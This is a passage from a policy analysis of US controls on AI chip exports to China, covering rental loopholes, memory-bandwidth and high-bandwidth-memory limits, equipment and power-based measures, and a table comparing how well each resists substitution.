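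The rule covers some chips below the main per-chip threshold of 4,800 TPP, because one of the two export categories it applies to includes the weaker chips that need only advance notice for export to China. It therefore covers a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 2, but not one with the H20's specifications, which fall below both tiers. A data centre in Thailand could install any number of chips like the H20 and rent them to Chinese companies without triggering this licence requirement. This is the same gap that elsewhere lets buyers substitute many weaker chips for fewer powerful ones.

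It is less clear whether such chips count toward the total at a site that also has covered chips. Suppose an operator rents out 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s. The H100s total 11.1 million TPP and the whole site totals 13.4 million, so the site exceeds the limit only if the H20s count. Morrison Foerster names the aggregation method as one of the main issues companies should raise before comments close on 19 January 2027.

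#### Other ways round

Rentals used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can train a language model, and the large Chinese internet companies do both kinds of work. The exemption comes with reporting requirements, so it depends heavily on what operators report.

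The headquarters test can miss companies with close ties to China. Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean, but Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Such companies are also hard to audit. Grunewald notes that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

The new rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

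To make evasion harder, the bureau now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule catches the most people by mistake here, because a Brazilian bank with no Chinese customers needs a licence while a nearby American cloud company that files the reports doesn't.

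#### Responses

The first effects went beyond what the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans on hold. These are early reports, and shipments may resume once the bureau starts granting licences.

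China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers. This gives Chinese companies abroad another source of computing power, although Huawei is itself short of chips.

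The rule needs help from the countries where the data centres are. Malaysia said it welcomed data centres but would "not allow itself to be used" to get round export controls, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Washington has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. These threats give the rule more reach than most, but they may also persuade some governments to depend less on American chips.

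The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. As a statute, it would be much harder for a later administration to undo than a regulation. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the Commerce rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

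### A ceiling that follows Chinese chips

In 2025, Moolenaar proposed replacing a fixed ceiling on chips sold to China with one that would move with the best chips China could make for itself. American companies could have sold chips only slightly better than Huawei's. The proposal would also have limited the quantity sold, capping China's aggregate AI computing power at 10 per cent of America's.

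The SCALE Act, a 2026 bill, has a simpler formula. It would set the ceiling at 110 per cent of the performance of China's best mass-produced chip.

#### Quality over quantity

The case for limiting chip quality is that each weak chip a developer adds lowers utilisation and requires more networking. Importing chips that are hardly better than domestic ones does little to reduce these problems. American companies keep some sales, and Chinese developers keep writing software for American chips. Officials can also check a chip's speed more easily than they can count every chip in China.

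A moving ceiling also stays relevant as Chinese chips improve, whereas a fixed threshold must be revised repeatedly to do so. It ties the limit to what American exports add to Chinese capabilities. Refusing to sell a chip achieves less if Huawei can already make an equivalent one in large numbers.

Huawei can't make enough chips, so an unlimited supply of American chips 10 per cent better than Huawei's would make up the shortage.

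The arithmetic makes the quality argument look even weaker. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,100, so a ceiling at 110 per cent of that would be about 13,300. Matching the legal TPP of 10,000 B300s would take about 42,000 chips at that ceiling, compared with about 35,000 H200s. Lowering the ceiling from the H200's level would therefore increase the number of chips needed by less than a fifth. Halving the number of chips that China may buy would have a much larger effect.

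#### Which chip is China's best?

The formula depends on which chip officials choose as the reference. Measured by TPP, the results would be:

| China's best mass-produced chip | TPP | Ceiling at 110 per cent | H200 allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | about 8,000 | about 8,800 | No |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,100 | about 13,300 | No |
| Ascend 960 (planned for 2027) | about 16,000 | about 17,600 | Yes |

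Today the bill would be stricter than the January policy, under which chips with a TPP of up to 21,000 can be considered for export. Once Huawei produced the Ascend 960 in volume, the H200 would become legal again, which may be reasonable because China would have an equivalent. But officials would first have to decide how many chips count as mass production, and how many of those contain foreign memory. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four, so these counts would be open to dispute.

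Companies would also have reasons to influence the answer. Nvidia would benefit from evidence that Huawei's chips were fast and plentiful. Huawei might prefer to look weaker if it wanted Washington to keep Huawei's competitors out of the Chinese market. The government would need to test its own samples, because a chip's advertised speed can be wrong and Huawei has not always published one.

Moolenaar's 10 per cent limit deals with the shortage directly, but it requires an even harder count:

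room for exports = 10% of American compute − Chinese-made compute − smuggled and rented compute

China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. A cap of 10 per cent of America's total would have left no room for exports unless America had more than 20 million. An American agency can estimate these totals, but it can directly change only the exports it licenses. If Chinese production alone exceeded the cap, Washington would have to stop selling, but that would not bring China's total back down.

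### Counting memory as well as arithmetic

Every measure so far uses TPP, which is a poor guide to how quickly a chip generates text. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025), August Ning and David Wentzlaff, computer architects at Princeton University, simulated language models running on chip designs that comply with the American limits. A designer who can't add arithmetic speed can still improve the memory system, which helps most with generating text. Ning and Wentzlaff suggested that regulators look at features of a chip's architecture, including its memory, instead of relying on headline performance. Their results come from simulations, but Nvidia took the same approach with a real chip, the H20.

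A comparison with a gaming card shows what a memory measure would change. The figures are Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 |

The gaming card's TPP is more than twice the H20's. But the H20 has four times the memory bandwidth of the gaming card and slightly more than the H100. A memory-bandwidth threshold of 2,000 gigabytes per second would cover both data-centre chips but not the gaming card.

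CSET pointed out that the American rules catch some ordinary processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to separate out gaming cards and similar products by asking whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres, but a company can change its marketing more easily than a chip's memory. A test based on memory would catch fewer ordinary processors, though it would still catch a few made for scientific computing.

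The January policy already limits memory bandwidth, but its limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second is well above the H20's bandwidth. The policy counts bandwidth to HBM and to the cheaper memory on gaming cards, whether or not the memory is in the same package as the processor. A maker can't avoid the policy by moving memory to the far side of a link, because any bandwidth that doesn't count as memory bandwidth must count as interconnect. But the definition leaves out memory built into the processor die itself. A designer could put more memory there, but would then need many more chips to hold a large model.

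A memory-bandwidth threshold wouldn't stop substitution by itself, because it would also apply to each chip separately, and text generation is the work that developers can most easily spread over many chips. Two chips with 1,900 gigabytes per second each would fall under a limit of 2,000 and together nearly match an H20's bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth would be more useful as a second total. Under a cap of 12 million TPP that counted every chip, a customer could rent either 758 H100s, with a combined memory bandwidth of about 2,500 terabytes per second, or about 5,070 H20s, with 20,300. The cap would treat these clusters as equal, although the H20s could read memory eight times as fast. Also capping total memory bandwidth would limit this difference, and exporters already report both TPP and memory bandwidth for each chip.

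### Memory stacks and chipmaking machines

Controls on inputs can limit Chinese-made chips as well as imported ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best example. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs about 2.1 times as much HBM per unit of peak speed as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, so a buyer who substitutes weaker chips reaches an HBM limit sooner.

Outside China, three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Few products other than AI chips need HBM, so the controls have little effect on other goods. Customs officers would struggle to find smuggled HBM, but officials can ask the three manufacturers about their customers. HBM stockpiled before a control takes effect is harder to deal with, as Samsung's last-minute shipments to China in December 2024 showed. A future control would work better if it took effect on the day officials announced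 it.

The chip sales Washington allows also weaken the HBM controls. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt, and each H200 carries 141 gigabytes. The 900,000 H200s allowed under the January cap would contain as much HBM as about 990,000 Ascend 910Cs, four times the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish with Chinese-made memory in 2026. Blocking separate HBM stacks so strictly makes little sense while so much of the same memory can enter China inside finished chips.

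HBM controls will become less effective as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. CXMT needs chipmaking machines to expand, so equipment controls will stay effective for longer. Substituting SMIC's chips for Nvidia's also increases demand for these machines, because SMIC needs more machine hours per wafer than TSMC and has to make several chips to replace one of Nvidia's.

Chipmaking machines need spare parts and regular servicing, so a supplier usually knows which factory has its machine, although it may not know what the factory makes with it. The same deep-ultraviolet machine can make parts for AI chips and for cars, so the main unintended effect of a broad ban is to hurt ordinary chipmaking in China and the Western companies that supply it.

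Chinese companies have already bought so many chipmaking machines that a ban on new ones may come too late to do much to limit production of logic dies, unless it also covers parts and servicing. It could still slow HBM production, where Chinese capacity is much smaller.

No country can enforce equipment controls alone. Dutch and Japanese companies make nearly all advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies compete with American ones in other tools. The Associated Press reports that one Senate bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Companies in those countries would lose sales, so their governments may resist, but three governments can agree much more easily than all the countries that could host a data centre.

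### Optical and network parts

An American ban on finished optical transceivers would hardly affect Huawei, even though a CloudMatrix relies on them where Nvidia's rack uses copper. Chinese companies are among the world's largest producers of these transceivers, and Huawei designs its own switches. American data centres also buy transceivers from Chinese companies, so China could retaliate by withholding them.

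A narrower control could cover the chips inside a transceiver that clean up the signal, some of which come from American companies. Huawei's planned Hi-ONE optics omit those chips. If the optics work as Huawei describes, the control would push the company towards a design it already intends to use. A control could cover lasers instead, but telephone and internet companies also need them, so mistakes would be common.

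Restricting the link speed of each exported chip would avoid the supply problem, because Nvidia builds the links into the chip. The government tried this in 2022, and DeepSeek showed how much of the lost performance software could recover. The restriction would still have some value for fast inference, where large groups of closely connected chips have a clear advantage.

### Facility power

Every cluster needs electricity, whoever made its chips. A government could require large data centres to report their power capacity, or countries could agree to limit it. The difficulty is that a megawatt buys very different amounts of computing power:

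NVL72: 180 petaflops ÷ 0.145 megawatts = about 1,240 petaflops per megawatt

CloudMatrix 384: 300 petaflops ÷ 0.559 megawatts = about 540 petaflops per megawatt

A power limit under-counts the computing capacity of sites that use efficient machines. Suppose a law required every AI site drawing more than 100 megawatts to register. A site with 100 exaflops of NVL72s would draw about 81 megawatts and would not have to register, while a site of the same speed using CloudMatrix machines would draw about 186 megawatts and would have to. These figures are based on peak 16-bit speeds and leave out cooling.

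This bias helps find a country that substitutes electricity for chip quality. Using more than twice the power requires more transformers and cooling equipment, and usually a larger building, all of which are hard to hide from satellites or the grid operator. But the bias is a serious flaw if the aim is to treat equal amounts of computing power equally, and it would grow if the best chips improved faster than the others. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, a fixed power limit would allow about twice as much computing power after two years and nearly four times as much after four.

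Officials can also use power capacity to detect chips that aren't where their buyer claims. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, in a case that led American prosecutors to charge a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling. Grunewald observes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred. Comparing shipments with local power capacity takes little effort and no access to the site, and it could have led an official to ask questions long before any trial.

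Physical monitoring works only for large quantities of computing power. The 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule corresponds to about 0.6 megawatts of NVL72 racks or 1.4 megawatts of CloudMatrix machines. A site that small could fit inside an ordinary office or factory, where satellites would not detect it, so officials would need customer records to enforce the limit.

A power reading also can't distinguish an AI cluster from an ordinary cloud data centre or a bitcoin mine, so a limit on facility power would catch many harmless sites. Limiting power at foreign sites would require a treaty, because the United States can't ration Chinese electricity. Until there is one, power is much more useful for checking compliance with other limits than as a limit itself.

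### Comparing the measures

For chips that American companies still sell or rent out, the strongest option is a pair of limits, one on total TPP and one on total memory bandwidth, each covering sales and rentals together. Both totals need to include weak chips. These limits can't reduce what Huawei makes from Chinese parts, but the controls on HBM and equipment have a better chance of doing so. A per-chip ceiling would still be useful alongside these measures, mainly because it is easy to check. The table shows how well each measure would defend against substitution by China.

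| Measure | Resists substitution? | Can officials observe it? | Whom does it catch by mistake? | Does it work across borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed per-chip TPP threshold | Poorly | Easily, by testing a chip | Buyers of some gaming cards and other processors | For American-designed chips, but not for Chinese-made ones |
| Cap on total TPP sold | Well for arithmetic, poorly for memory-limited work | Legal sales, but not smuggling | Few if it targets one country, many if it covers the world | Only for chips the United States can license |
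| Limit on TPP rented abroad | Fairly well, except with chips below both tiers | With customer records | Buyers in the five countries that need licences | With help from host governments |
| Ceiling tied to China's best chip | Poorly without a cap on quantity | Only with good data on Chinese production | Similar to a fixed threshold | For American-designed chips |
| Memory-bandwidth threshold | Poorly per chip, well as a total | Easily, by testing a chip | Some scientific users | For American-designed chips |
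| HBM controls | Well, until Chinese production grows | Through three manufacturers | Few | With South Korea |
| Equipment controls | Well, but slowly | Through suppliers and servicing | Makers of ordinary chips | With the Netherlands and Japan |
| Optical and network controls | Poorly, because China makes its own | With difficulty | Telecoms and cloud companies | Hardly at all |
| Facility-power limit | Well, but it under-counts efficient chips | Easily for large sites | Ordinary data centres and bitcoin mines | Only by treaty |
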